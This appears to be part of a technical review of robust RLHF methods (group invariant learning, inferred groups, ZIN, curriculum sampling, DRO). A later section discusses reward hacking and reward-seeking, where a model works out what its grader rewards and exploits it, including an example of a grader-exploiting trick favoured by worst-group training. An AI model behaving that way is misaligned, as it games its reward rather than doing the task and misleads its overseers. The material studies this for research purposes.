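A response can score badly because the prompt is hard, or because the reward model scores responses to that kind of prompt inaccurately. In the second case, a weaker KL penalty lets the policy drift further towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

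Most of the later evidence suggests that high scores are the bigger danger. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that adding five million new prompts to an existing million didn't improve a model at ByteDance. About 90% of the new prompts had rewards above 0.5, the level at which a response is supposed to match a good reference answer, but manual inspection showed that many of the high-scoring responses were hacked and worse than the reference. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores. Training went better when the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, which raised the overall test score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% instead made results worse. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025)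 also reports that very large rewards can fail to reflect real quality and that optimisation is more stable where rewards are low.

Low reward scores were also fairly reliable on code, where unit tests show whether a response is correct. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that rewards tracked correctness better at the top and bottom of the range than in the middle. For their starting model, rewards explained 0.886 of the variation in actual scores over all responses, and 0.952 over only the best- and worst-scored response to each prompt.

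These results make the adaptive penalty seem more reasonable, but they don't fully apply to it. The code result concerns single responses in a domain with clear right answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues normalised the scores within each task domain before choosing the lowest, because score distributions differed between domains. Group invariant learning has no domain labels, so it can't do this, and its difficult group may partly consist of the kinds of task that the reward model generally scores low.

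Two of the method's inventors, Wei Shen and Rui Zheng, took a more cautious approach the following year in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). This approach subtracts from each reward the average reward of several responses that the starting model gave to the same prompt. The paper's analysis of rewards of 0 and 1 includes the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$, where $c_0$ is the chance that the reward model accepts a bad response and $c_1$ the chance that it rejects a good one. The factor is 0.8 when both error rates are 10% and 0.4 when both are 30%. Another factor shrinks the reward on difficult prompts, which the paper justifies by arguing that such prompts may be ambiguous or badly worded. This is nearly the opposite of giving hard data more freedom. In the experiments, however, the policy tended to improve more on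 prompts where the starting model had scored badly.

### Results against the methods of 2023

For dialogue, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 52,000 conversations that users had shared with the public, and then trained it with Anthropic's HH dataset, about 161,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. For summarisation they used posts from the website Reddit, with human preferences between pairs of summaries (the TL;DR dataset). They compared the result with four others: the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning (SFT), PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, and DPO, or direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves and needs no reward model. Human judges and GPT-4 saw pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced which. GPT-4's verdicts, as rounded percentages of wins, ties and losses for group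 invariant learning, were:

| Opponent | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59 / 21 / 20 | 40 / 53 / 8 | 78 / 12 / 10 |
| PPO | 58 / 25 / 17 | 40 / 55 / 5 | 46 / 22 / 32 |
| PPO with KL | 40 / 34 / 26 | 30 / 64 / 7 | 34 / 48 / 18 |
| DPO | 30 / 41 / 30 | 33 / 53 / 14 | 30 / 48 / 22 |

The human judges gave similar verdicts. The large wins over plain PPO on dialogue are weak evidence for the method, because PPO without a KL penalty became unstable in training and tended to end in meaningless text. PPO with the penalty and DPO are more meaningful comparisons. The method beat PPO with the penalty on all three kinds of prompt. On harmful prompts it only tied with DPO according to GPT-4, while the human judges gave it a small lead, 30.5% to 26.5%.

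A significance test in the appendix provides weaker support than it appears to, because it checks only whether wins, ties and losses depart from a 1:1:1 ratio. They do for every opponent, with a p-value of 0.014 for DPO. But the results against DPO on harmful prompts also depart from that ratio, because there are many ties, even though the two methods perform equally well there. A useful test would check whether wins outnumber losses.

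GPT-4's instructions also affect what a win means. Even for summaries, GPT-4 had to assess potential harm and any negative impact on the user and society before choosing the better text, so a win on a summary doesn't reflect accuracy alone. The sample responses in the appendix give some idea of how large the difference is on harmful prompts. When asked for the best time to rob a Girl Scout cookie table, the PPO policy with a KL penalty compares mornings with evenings. The group-invariant policy also discusses when stealing would be easier, but ends by advising against the theft as illegal and unethical.

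Zheng and colleagues tested generalisation on harmful prompts from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and on summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The method's win rates were mostly higher than on familiar data, though they fell slightly against SFT and DPO on summaries. It lost to plain PPO on 12.8% of summaries, down from 32.2% on familiar data. During training, the method's return rose and levelled off, while PPO's rose and then fell. After training, its rewards had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while PPO's had a long tail.

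The ablation runs compare partial versions of the method with PPO plus a KL penalty. Subtracting losses from wins gives these margins, in percentage points:

| Version | Harmful | Helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty and adaptive KL | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive KL only | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO on inferred groups | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

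The variance penalty accounts for more of the gain than the adaptive KL penalty, and using both gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The last row replaces the variance penalty with the worst-group objective, applied to groups inferred by the same kind of classifier. This variant has smaller margins than the full method on all three kinds of prompt, though it does better than the variance penalty alone on harmful prompts.

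### Lowering the better group

A policy can reduce the variance by improving on the worse group or by getting worse on the better one. If two equally large groups have returns of 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.04, so the objective is $0.6 - 0.04\beta$. A policy with a return of 0.4 on both groups has zero variance, so its objective is 0.4 for any $\beta$. When $\beta$ exceeds 5, this second policy has the higher objective, even though its return is lower on one group and no higher on the other.

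Partial lowering pays even sooner. If $d = R_1 - R_2$ is the lead of the better group, the gradient of the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \beta d)\,\nabla R_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \beta d)\,\nabla R_2$$

So the variance penalty is equivalent to a weighting rule. It moves weight from the better group to the worse one in proportion to the gap, as a robust method should, but when $\beta d$ exceeds 1, the weight on the better group becomes negative and training lowers that group's return. In the example, where the gap is 0.4, this happens when $\beta$ exceeds 2.5. It can't happen with the worst-group objective, because its weights are never negative.

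The penalty comes from supervised learning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced it as V-REx and treats this behaviour as an acceptable trade-off, acknowledging that the method may raise the error on the best-performing domains. Its main example uses handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label better than their shape does in the training data, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test data. A model that relies on colour has unequal errors across the training domains. Equalising those errors forces the model to use shape, which raises its training error but makes it perform much better on the test data.

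Lowering the better group's performance helps in that example because the model did better there by using a shortcut. The same reasoning could apply to RLHF when the better group's high rewards come from reward hacking, but not when that group is just easier. The V-REx paper acknowledges that the penalty doesn't distinguish a domain the model has yet to learn from one that is inherently noisy, so it can make predictions equally bad everywhere. In RLHF, a reward model gives some prompts low scores however good the response, so training can't raise their rewards to match those of easier prompts.

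*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this problem *levelling down*, where a system achieves equality by making a better-off group worse off without any resulting gain for the others. The paper attributes it to measuring fairness only by the differences between groups, and proposes minimum acceptable rates for each group instead. The analogue here would be a minimum return for each group. If one group's return fell below the minimum, the policy would have to raise it, and would gain nothing by lowering the other group's return.

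How close group invariant learning comes to levelling down depends on its coefficient and the scale of the returns. Zheng and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$ and clipped reward scores at 5. If group returns are on the same scale as those scores, the gap is at most 10 and the weights in the gradient stay between 0.9 and 1.1. That rules out levelling down, but it also makes the penalty's correction surprisingly mild, given that the penalty produces most of the gain. However, they define $R(\tau)$ as the sum of returns over all the tokens of a response, so gaps could be many times larger, which would strengthen the correction and increase the risk of levelling down.

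The paper's sensitivity test shows that the coefficient $\beta$ must be chosen carefully. At $\beta = 1$, the policy lost to PPO with a KL penalty by about ten points on both harmful prompts and summaries, though it still won on helpful prompts. Levelling down would produce such a decline, but so would a noisy penalty that outweighs the reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy was slightly behind on summaries, with 28.9% wins and 30.8% losses, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that any value from 0.01 to 0.1 beats PPO.

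### What the inferred groups leave out

The narrowing gap between the two groups is not good evidence of robustness. The classifier assigns the groups to widen the gap and the policy is trained to narrow it, so a smaller gap mainly shows that the policy's training worked. It also doesn't show whether the worse group improved or the better group declined.

Zheng and colleagues report no scores on independently chosen groups, such as medical questions or requests in a particular language, in the main results or the appendix. They give separate results for three named categories (harmful prompts, helpful prompts and summaries), but they don't break these down by topic or give the worst result among the topics. The win rates wouldn't show which group does worst anyway, because each one compares two policies on the same prompts. The margin over PPO with a KL penalty is 14.5 points on harmful prompts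 and 22.8 on helpful ones. Performance may have improved on both kinds of prompt while the gap between them grew.

The groups may well pick out long questions that topic labels would hide, but because they follow return, they can also miss a weakness that a person would consider obvious. If the policy is slightly worse at law than at cooking throughout, the classifier will probably not separate the two subjects, because grouping the poor answers from both gives a wider gap in return. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* found a related limitation in classifiers, which could still rely on misleading patterns when trained with existing methods that use inferred groups.

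The classifier groups individual trajectories, but robustness usually concerns performance across kinds of prompt. Training collects eight rollouts per prompt, so a good and a bad response to the same prompt can land in different groups. To the extent that this happens, the variance penalty reduces the spread among responses to one prompt and does little to shift training effort from easy kinds of prompt to hard ones.

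With ten groups instead of two, the margin over PPO with a KL penalty rose from 14.5 to 31.4 points on harmful prompts, hardly changed on helpful ones, and fell from 16.4 to 7.3 on summaries. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the number of groups makes little difference above three and suggest choosing a slightly larger number when in doubt, although their summary results favour two groups over ten.

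### What later work has taken up

More later work has built on the adaptive KL penalty than on the adversarial classifier, although the methods differ in which data get the weaker penalty. *GuirlVG* (2025) trains models to locate buttons and other elements on a screen, and strengthens the penalty as the reward rises, on the assumption that high-reward responses are the most likely to be over-optimised. This beat the best fixed coefficient by 1.8%. *APO* (2025), for reasoning about images and text, weakens the penalty on successful responses to harder prompts. Both adjust the penalty in the same direction as Zheng and colleagues.

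*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) does the opposite, with a penalty coefficient of $\beta_0 - A$, where $A$ is the advantage. If $\beta_0$ is 1, the coefficient is 0.5 for a response with an advantage of 0.5, and 1.5 for one with an advantage of −0.5. The argument is that the policy should move freely towards responses that have proved good, and stay close to its original abilities where its responses are poor. The two positions can agree when a response to a hard prompt has a high advantage, since both *APO* and this method would then relax the penalty. They conflict over poor responses, to which group invariant learning allows the most freedom.

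The classifier depends on PPO's critic, which GRPO lacks, so using the method with GRPO would require a separate network or another way of forming groups. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines invariance with GRPO by using groups that are known in advance. It samples responses both to "anchor" prompts, whose answers a program can verify, and to open-ended prompts, and estimates the reward gap between the two from the same rollouts. The 2023 win rates have no well-known independent replication, so the evidence for inferring the groups adversarially still comes from the original experiments with one seven-billion-parameter model.

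## What can be learned about hidden groups from unlabelled data

The idea of inferring groups comes from research on classifiers. The usual worry there is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a watery background in pictures of waterbirds. Two methods from 2021, EIIL and Just Train Twice, try to stop classifiers from relying on such features, without using group labels for the training examples. Both assume that an ordinary classifier will learn the spurious feature first. A theorem from 2022 shows that every method of this kind needs an assumption or extra information.

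### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Elliot Creager and colleagues developed Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), where "environment" means a data group. EIIL first trains an ordinary classifier, then freezes it and searches for the split of the training examples on which the classifier violates invariance most. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, the search tends to put birds on their usual background in one group and the remaining birds in the other. Finally, EIIL trains a new classifier across the two inferred groups, for example with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every group. This differs from requiring equal returns, because a group with noisier labels may still have a higher error.

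Just Train Twice is simpler. It trains a first model, then trains a second model with several times the usual weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relied on backgrounds, waterbirds on land count for much more in the second model's training.

The trainer has to decide how long to train the first model and how heavily to weight its errors. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ZIN* that Just Train Twice makes these choices using a small validation set with group labels. They don't say how EIIL's settings were chosen. Labelling a small set costs far less than labelling the whole training set, but somebody still has to decide which groups matter. Just Train Twice therefore removes the need for group labels only in the training data. Similarly, a developer who tunes a label-free method for language models by comparing its scores on named domains has used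 domain labels, even if the training algorithm never receives them.

### Two explanations for the same data

Lin and colleagues show with a small example what unlabelled data leave open. The data are pictures of the digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green, each with a label of 0 or 1. The pictures come from two groups of equal size, and the trainer doesn't know which picture belongs to which group. Either of two processes could have produced them:

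- In the *shape process*, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both groups. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in group 1 and 90% in group 2.
- In the *colour process*, the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both groups. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in group 1 and 70% in group 2.

For 10,000 pictures, the expected counts are as follows:

| Matches the label | Shape process, group 1 | Shape process, group 2 | Colour process, group 1 | Colour process, group 2 | Pooled, either process |
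|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

The shape process and the colour process produce identical pooled counts, so collecting more pooled data won't show which one produced the data. A robust classifier should use shape in the first case and colour in the second. With group labels, the trainer can easily choose between them by checking which feature is equally reliable in both groups.

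Colour predicts the label better than shape in the pooled data, at 85% against 75%, so suppose the first model follows colour and gets 1,500 pictures wrong. If we upweight those errors by counting each one six times, colour matches the label in only 8,500 of 17,500 weighted examples, or 49%, which makes it useless as a predictor. Shape still matches the label in 75%, so the second model learns shape, which is the right outcome only if the shape process generated the data.

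Lin and colleagues built both datasets from handwritten digits and tested several methods on new pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Shape process | Colour process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true groups | 66.4 | 84.7 |

On the shape process, EIIL did about as well as IRM did with the true groups. On the colour process, EIIL still relied on shape, and ordinary training beat it by 62 points. Testing only the shape process could therefore make group labels seem unnecessary. Learning from Failure, which also concentrates on a first model's errors, behaved more like ordinary training, with 21.2% on the shape process and 74.2% on the colour process, so upweighting errors doesn't always switch features as cleanly as in the arithmetic above.

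Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that extends the example to pooled data in general. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. Whenever spurious features are present, some other process generates exactly the same pooled distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process. The trainer therefore can't identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels without adding an assumption or more information.

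Existing methods add assumptions, often without stating them. EIIL, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature. Heterogeneous risk minimization relies on the assumption that spurious features differ more between clusters of data than causal ones do. Such assumptions can be reasonable. For example, someone who knows that the background doesn't determine a bird's species has good reason to treat it as spurious. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions explicitly.

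The theorem concerns classifiers and the identification of causes, so it doesn't rule out every goal of a group-robust method. A trainer can raise a policy's accuracy on the prompts it currently fails without knowing which features are invariant. It is harder to justify the stronger claim that what the policy has learned will also work on new kinds of prompt.

### What extra information has to provide

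Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, assumes that every training example comes with some auxiliary information $Z$, such as the date or place of collection. A network $\rho$ sorts the examples into groups using $Z$ alone. For the features the model currently uses, ZIN compares the loss of one shared classifier with that of separate classifiers for each group. If the separate classifiers have a lower loss, the relation between those features and the label must vary between the groups, and ZIN penalises the model by the difference. The grouping network is trained to maximise this penalty, while the model is trained to use features that predict well and keep the penalty small.

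Whether this works depends on $Z$. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once we know $X$, let $X_v$ be the invariant features, and let $X_s^k$ be any one of the spurious features. The two conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

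The first condition is that the auxiliary information $Z$ adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. Otherwise, ZIN would penalise those features too. The second condition is that, for each spurious feature, some grouping based on $Z$ gives groups in which the feature relates differently to the label.

In the shape process, a record of which group each picture came from meets both conditions, because it changes how well colour predicts the label but not how well shape does. The signal is faint, though, because the penalty for using both features is only about 0.012 bits, which noise could easily hide on a small dataset. Using both features leaves about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the label, against 0.81 for shape alone, so the trainer has to multiply the penalty by more than 24 before shape alone becomes the better choice.

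The two conditions, together with some technical assumptions and a suitable penalty weight, are sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features. Lin and colleagues also prove that violating either condition can make the method fail. The proofs cover choosing among features that are already separated, with an extension to linear combinations, but they don't cover general nonlinear networks such as language models.

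Lin and colleagues show that the first condition fails when groups can depend on the label, or when each example can receive its own group weight, as in EIIL. For example, a grouping that depends on the label could put every picture whose shape matches its label in one group and all the others in another. Shape would then always be right in one group and always wrong in the other, so it would look unstable even though it is an invariant feature. The groups that Zheng and colleagues inferred from returns appear to have a similar weakness, though the theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

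ZIN did well in experiments where $Z$ was suitable. In one artificial dataset, a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the collection period and 70% in the second, while an invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout. With the time of collection as $Z$, ZIN scored 85.4% on the worst test set, close to the 85.5% of IRM with the true groups. Ordinary training scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. When the invariant feature was less reliable and the spurious one more stable, EIIL beat ordinary training by more than 50 points, so EIIL's performance depended heavily on which feature its first model learned.

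On CelebA, ZIN's worst-group accuracy rose as it received more auxiliary attributes. The task was to recognise smiling, which the researchers had correlated with gender in the training pictures. ZIN didn't receive the gender labels. With one other attribute as $Z$, it scored 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. It reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including youth, blond hair and glasses. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

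More information can also make results worse. One task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with test locations in Africa and training locations elsewhere. ZIN scored 66.1% when it grouped examples by latitude and longitude, and 62.5% when it used climate measurements. EIIL, which used neither, scored 64.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute ZIN's lower score to the climate measurements, which violate the first condition because they help to predict land cover directly.

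For a collection of prompts, the source website or the collection date might serve as $Z$. But these may also carry information about the correct answer, for example if one website contains mostly trick questions whose answer is "none of the above". The trainer can't tell whether they do from the pooled data alone and has to know something about how the prompts were collected.

### A tree of tasks from the policy's hidden states

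A language model's representations of prompts are another possible source of structure, since they reflect what the prompts mean. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses these representations to decide which prompts to train on. Its method, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum (BMC), organises the prompts into a tree of increasingly specific types and estimates during training which branches are most useful.

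To build the tree, the algorithm runs each prompt through the policy and averages the hidden states from one middle layer into a single vector. It then reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and groups them with a clustering method that determines the number of clusters automatically. Each cluster becomes a branch, and the procedure repeats inside it. The algorithm stops dividing a branch when it finds at most one cluster there, when the new clusters would be too small, or when a geometric test indicates that the branch's points form a single connected patch with few dimensions. The procedure requires no topic labels and takes little time compared with generating rollouts.

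BMC measures the usefulness of a prompt by the variance of its rollout rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each prompt it keeps an estimate $\mu$ of this value, a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its uncertainty, and a weight $m$ for the evidence so far. When new rollouts give a value $y$, a simplified form of the update is

$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad m' = m\,e^{-z^2}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \frac{m'\mu + y}{m' + 1}$$

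If the estimate is 0.8 with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $m = 4$, a new value of 0.9 is only half a standard deviation away and moves the estimate to 0.82. A new value of 0.2 is three standard deviations away, so the old evidence loses nearly all its weight and the estimate drops to about 0.2. This lets BMC respond when a prompt suddenly becomes easy. It could also make BMC overreact to an unlucky set of rollouts, but another formula sharply raises the uncertainty after a surprising value, which makes BMC more likely to sample the prompt again. BMC also gives more weight to a prompt's uncertainty at its next update if it hasn't sampled that prompt for a long time.

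After each batch, BMC combines its estimates for the prompts in each branch into one estimate for the branch, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If the prompts' estimates differ, it treats the branch's estimate as less certain. So a result on one prompt affects how often BMC samples related prompts, including ones it hasn't tried recently.

BMC fills each place in the next batch by making a separate trip down the tree. At every fork, it draws a random value from its probability distribution for each branch and follows the branch with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploiting what looks good with exploring what is uncertain. It also helps rare types of prompt, because two branches with equal estimates each get about half of the trips, even if one contains 95% of the prompts and the other 5%.

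McKenzie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K, which contains about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and the related algorithm GSPO. BMC and its partial versions first went through every prompt once, which took 136 steps. The comparison included a version without the tree, which selected prompts by their individual estimates, and one that used the tree but never updated its estimates.

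The adaptive methods increased the fraction of prompts that produced a gradient by roughly 40% over uniform sampling. Dynamic sampling raises that fraction to 100% by construction, but it took much more time. BMC learned the training problems at about the same speed with and without the tree, but with the tree it trained more on rare types of problem.

The tree partly reflects problem difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the usefulness estimates lay between branches, and compared it with 1,000 random partitions into clusters of the same sizes. The tree explained more of the variation than the random partitions did, even in runs that hadn't used it to choose prompts. But the share it explained was modest, so problems within a branch still differ a lot.

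No sampling method was best on every benchmark. With the 8B model and GSPO, BMC did well on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions far from the training data, and less well on several English mathematics tests. Dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics and other under-represented material. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this was partly because *DAPO*'s software keeps prompts in order of arrival and skips the surplus when a batch overflows. They also suggest that BMC improved abilities that the mathematics tests barely measure, though a simpler possibility is that the extra training on rare types left less training for common ones.

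A further experiment supports the view that the type of problem matters. McKenzie and colleagues biased BMC towards branches close to the problems of a chosen benchmark. Targeting AIME 2024 improved results on AIME-style competition problems, while targeting all the benchmarks together spread the gains more widely, including to Chinese mathematics. The fraction of prompts with a gradient and the speed of learning hardly changed, so the difference came from which problems the policy practised. The researchers acknowledge that a benchmark used in this way is no longer a proper held-out test.

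Like SEC, BMC targets varied rewards rather than low ones, so it isn't a worst-group method. Its tree could supply groups for a worst-group objective, but that wouldn't solve the problem Lin and colleagues raise, because the branches depend only on the prompts and the policy. Two processes that generate the same prompts and correct answers also produce the same tree, so the tree can't show which process is real.

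The coloured digits show how a sensible clustering can mislead. Suppose a clustering method separates red pictures from green ones, and the shape process produced the data. When the shape indicates a label of 1, that label is correct 94% of the time in one colour cluster and 35% in the other. Shape therefore looks unstable although it is the invariant feature, and the clusters violate ZIN's first condition. The hidden states do supply an assumption from pretraining about which prompts belong together. This assumption may be good for mathematics problems, and the comparison with random partitions suggests that it is better than none. McKenzie and colleagues use it to choose training problems and don't claim that it identifies causes.

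### Strategies that succeed in every group

Even perfect knowledge of the groups would leave some failures undetected, because comparing groups can expose a strategy only if its success differs between them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example from a video game. The designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Suppose we group the levels by length, background or number of obstacles. In every group, running right earns as much as looking for the coin would, so neither a worst-group objective nor an invariance constraint favours looking for the coin. In ZIN's terms, the second condition fails because no grouping of the training levels exposes the mistake, which would only show up in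 a level with the coin somewhere else.

A language model could adopt a strategy of this kind by working out what its grader rewards and aiming for that, a tendency known as *reward-seeking*. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to explore when reinforcement learning would strengthen it. In each training environment (here meaning a kind of task with its own reward), a share $u$ of the rollouts involves reasoning about the reward. Those rollouts earn $s$ on average and the others earn $\ell$, so the expected reward is

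$$J = u\,s + (1-u)\,\ell$$

If $u$ is a sigmoid function of an adjustable parameter, the gradient with respect to that parameter is $u(1-u)(s-\ell)$. Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common when it gets more reward than the ordinary approach, but slowly at first if it is rare. With $s = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0.4$, the gradient is 0.002 when $u$ is 1% and 0.05 when $u$ is 50%. Meanwhile, the policy also gets better at the ordinary approach, which may close the gap in reward before reward-seeking becomes dominant.

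Adding environments favours reward-seeking over environment-specific skills if reward-seeking transfers between environments and those skills don't. Suppose training in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in each of the others by a tenth as much as in that environment. With 100 environments, the total push towards reward-seeking is then 10.9 times as strong as with one. In the post's main example, reward-seeking starts with an advantage and local skills hardly transfer, so reward-seeking wins once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave broadly similar results.

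The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about transfer. The model has only two types of rollout and leaves out the possibility that ordinary skill also makes reward-seeking rollouts more successful. One commenter objects that thinking about the reward has a drawback and may not be worth learning if it still relies on local skill. Another points out that arithmetic also transfers between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Training on varied environments should favour whatever transfers, including the general reasoning that developers want.

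Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them.

Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues give a model synthetic documents about what its grader prefers and what someone else, such as its users, prefers, then measure which preferences its behaviour follows. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader was 33% in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86% in a version deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a similar comparison on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the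 effect. These comparisons test the presence or kind of reward training, not whether variety makes a difference. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

The connection to group-robust training is an inference, because these works don't study it. Suppose that honest problem-solving succeeds on 90%, 80% and 50% of the prompts in three equally large groups, while a trick that exploits the grader earns a reward on 70% of the prompts in each. Honest work scores higher on average (73% against 70%), but the trick scores higher in the worst group (70% against 50%), so the worst-group objective favours it. The trick also meets the invariance constraint exactly. Better grouping of the prompts won't remove this problem if the trick works equally well on all of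 them, but using different graders for different groups might. If unit tests grade one group and a reward model grades another, a trick that exploits only the reward model will fail in the first group and so score poorly on the worst-group objective.

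## Robustness without any groups: uncertainty sets and tail risk

Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't need groups. A trainer can choose a way of measuring the distance between distributions, choose a radius, and train for the worst distribution within that radius of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$, and $\rho$ is the radius. The distributions within the radius form the *uncertainty set*. The distance and the radius determine which changes in the data the model has to withstand.

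### Four ways to measure distance

*Total variation* measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A radius of 0.25 allows a quarter of the training weight to move from any examples to any others, or all to a single example.

The *chi-squared* distance is half the average squared relative change in weight, so one large change increases it more than many small changes of the same total size. Multiplying an example's weight by five adds sixteen times as much to the distance as doubling it. *KL divergence* instead uses the logarithm of the ratio of new to old weight, and the worst distribution in a KL set has weights that grow exponentially with the loss.

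On a fixed dataset, the sets defined by these three distances contain only distributions that reweight existing examples. The *Wasserstein* distance depends on how much probability moves and how far, so its set also contains distributions in which every example has changed slightly. These distributions can include a reworded prompt that isn't in the dataset, if the trainer's measure of similarity places it near one that is.

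Radii aren't comparable between distances. Suppose a tenth of the training prompts are legal questions and the deployed model receives only legal questions. The deployment distribution is then 0.9 from the training distribution in total variation, 2.3 in KL divergence and 4.5 in chi-squared distance. The Wasserstein distance depends on how much legal questions differ from the other prompts.

### The worst fraction of the data

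*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. For 1,000 prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the mean loss on the 100 prompts with the highest losses.

The CVaR is also an upper limit on the mean loss of every group of at least 100 prompts. No other 100 prompts can have a higher mean loss than the worst 100. A larger group's mean loss can't exceed that of its own 100 worst members, which can't exceed the CVaR. So if the CVaR is low, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data has a low mean loss, including groups nobody has identified.

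CVaR is a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every weighting in which no example has more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. This includes putting all the weight on a single group by scaling up its examples equally, as long as the group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

The protection can be very conservative. The 100 worst prompts usually come from many different topics, so every recognisable group may do much better than the CVaR suggests. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the CVaR can also stay the same even though the policy has improved. If the policy answers each prompt once, the worst tenth consists entirely of failures whether it gets 30% or 20% of the prompts wrong, so the CVaR of the reward is 0 in both cases.

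### Reweighting a minibatch

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies total variation sets to reward modelling, policy optimisation and DPO. Each algorithm finds the worst-case weights for the examples in a small batch, then uses them to take a training step.

For the reward model, the batch consists of preference pairs, and the loss of each pair is

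$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{good}}) - r(x, y_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded preference. A solver finds the weights that give the highest weighted loss while staying within $\rho$ of equal weights.

Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, and $\rho = 0.25$. With equal weights, the loss is 0.5. The worst weighting moves all of the easiest pair's weight to the hardest, so the weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.775. A chi-squared set of the same radius gives weights of about 0.09, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.54 and a loss of 0.804. It puts slightly more weight on the hardest pair but keeps some on the easiest, so the policy still learns a little from it.

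For policy optimisation, the algorithm generates a response to each prompt in the batch, scores it by its reward minus the KL penalty, and shifts weight towards the prompts with the lowest scores. The theoretical version uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In the experiments, Mandal and colleagues instead use PPO and scale its rewards and advantages by the weights. Because each prompt gets only one response at a time, a single unlucky response can make an easy prompt look hard.

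The third algorithm reweights the DPO loss:

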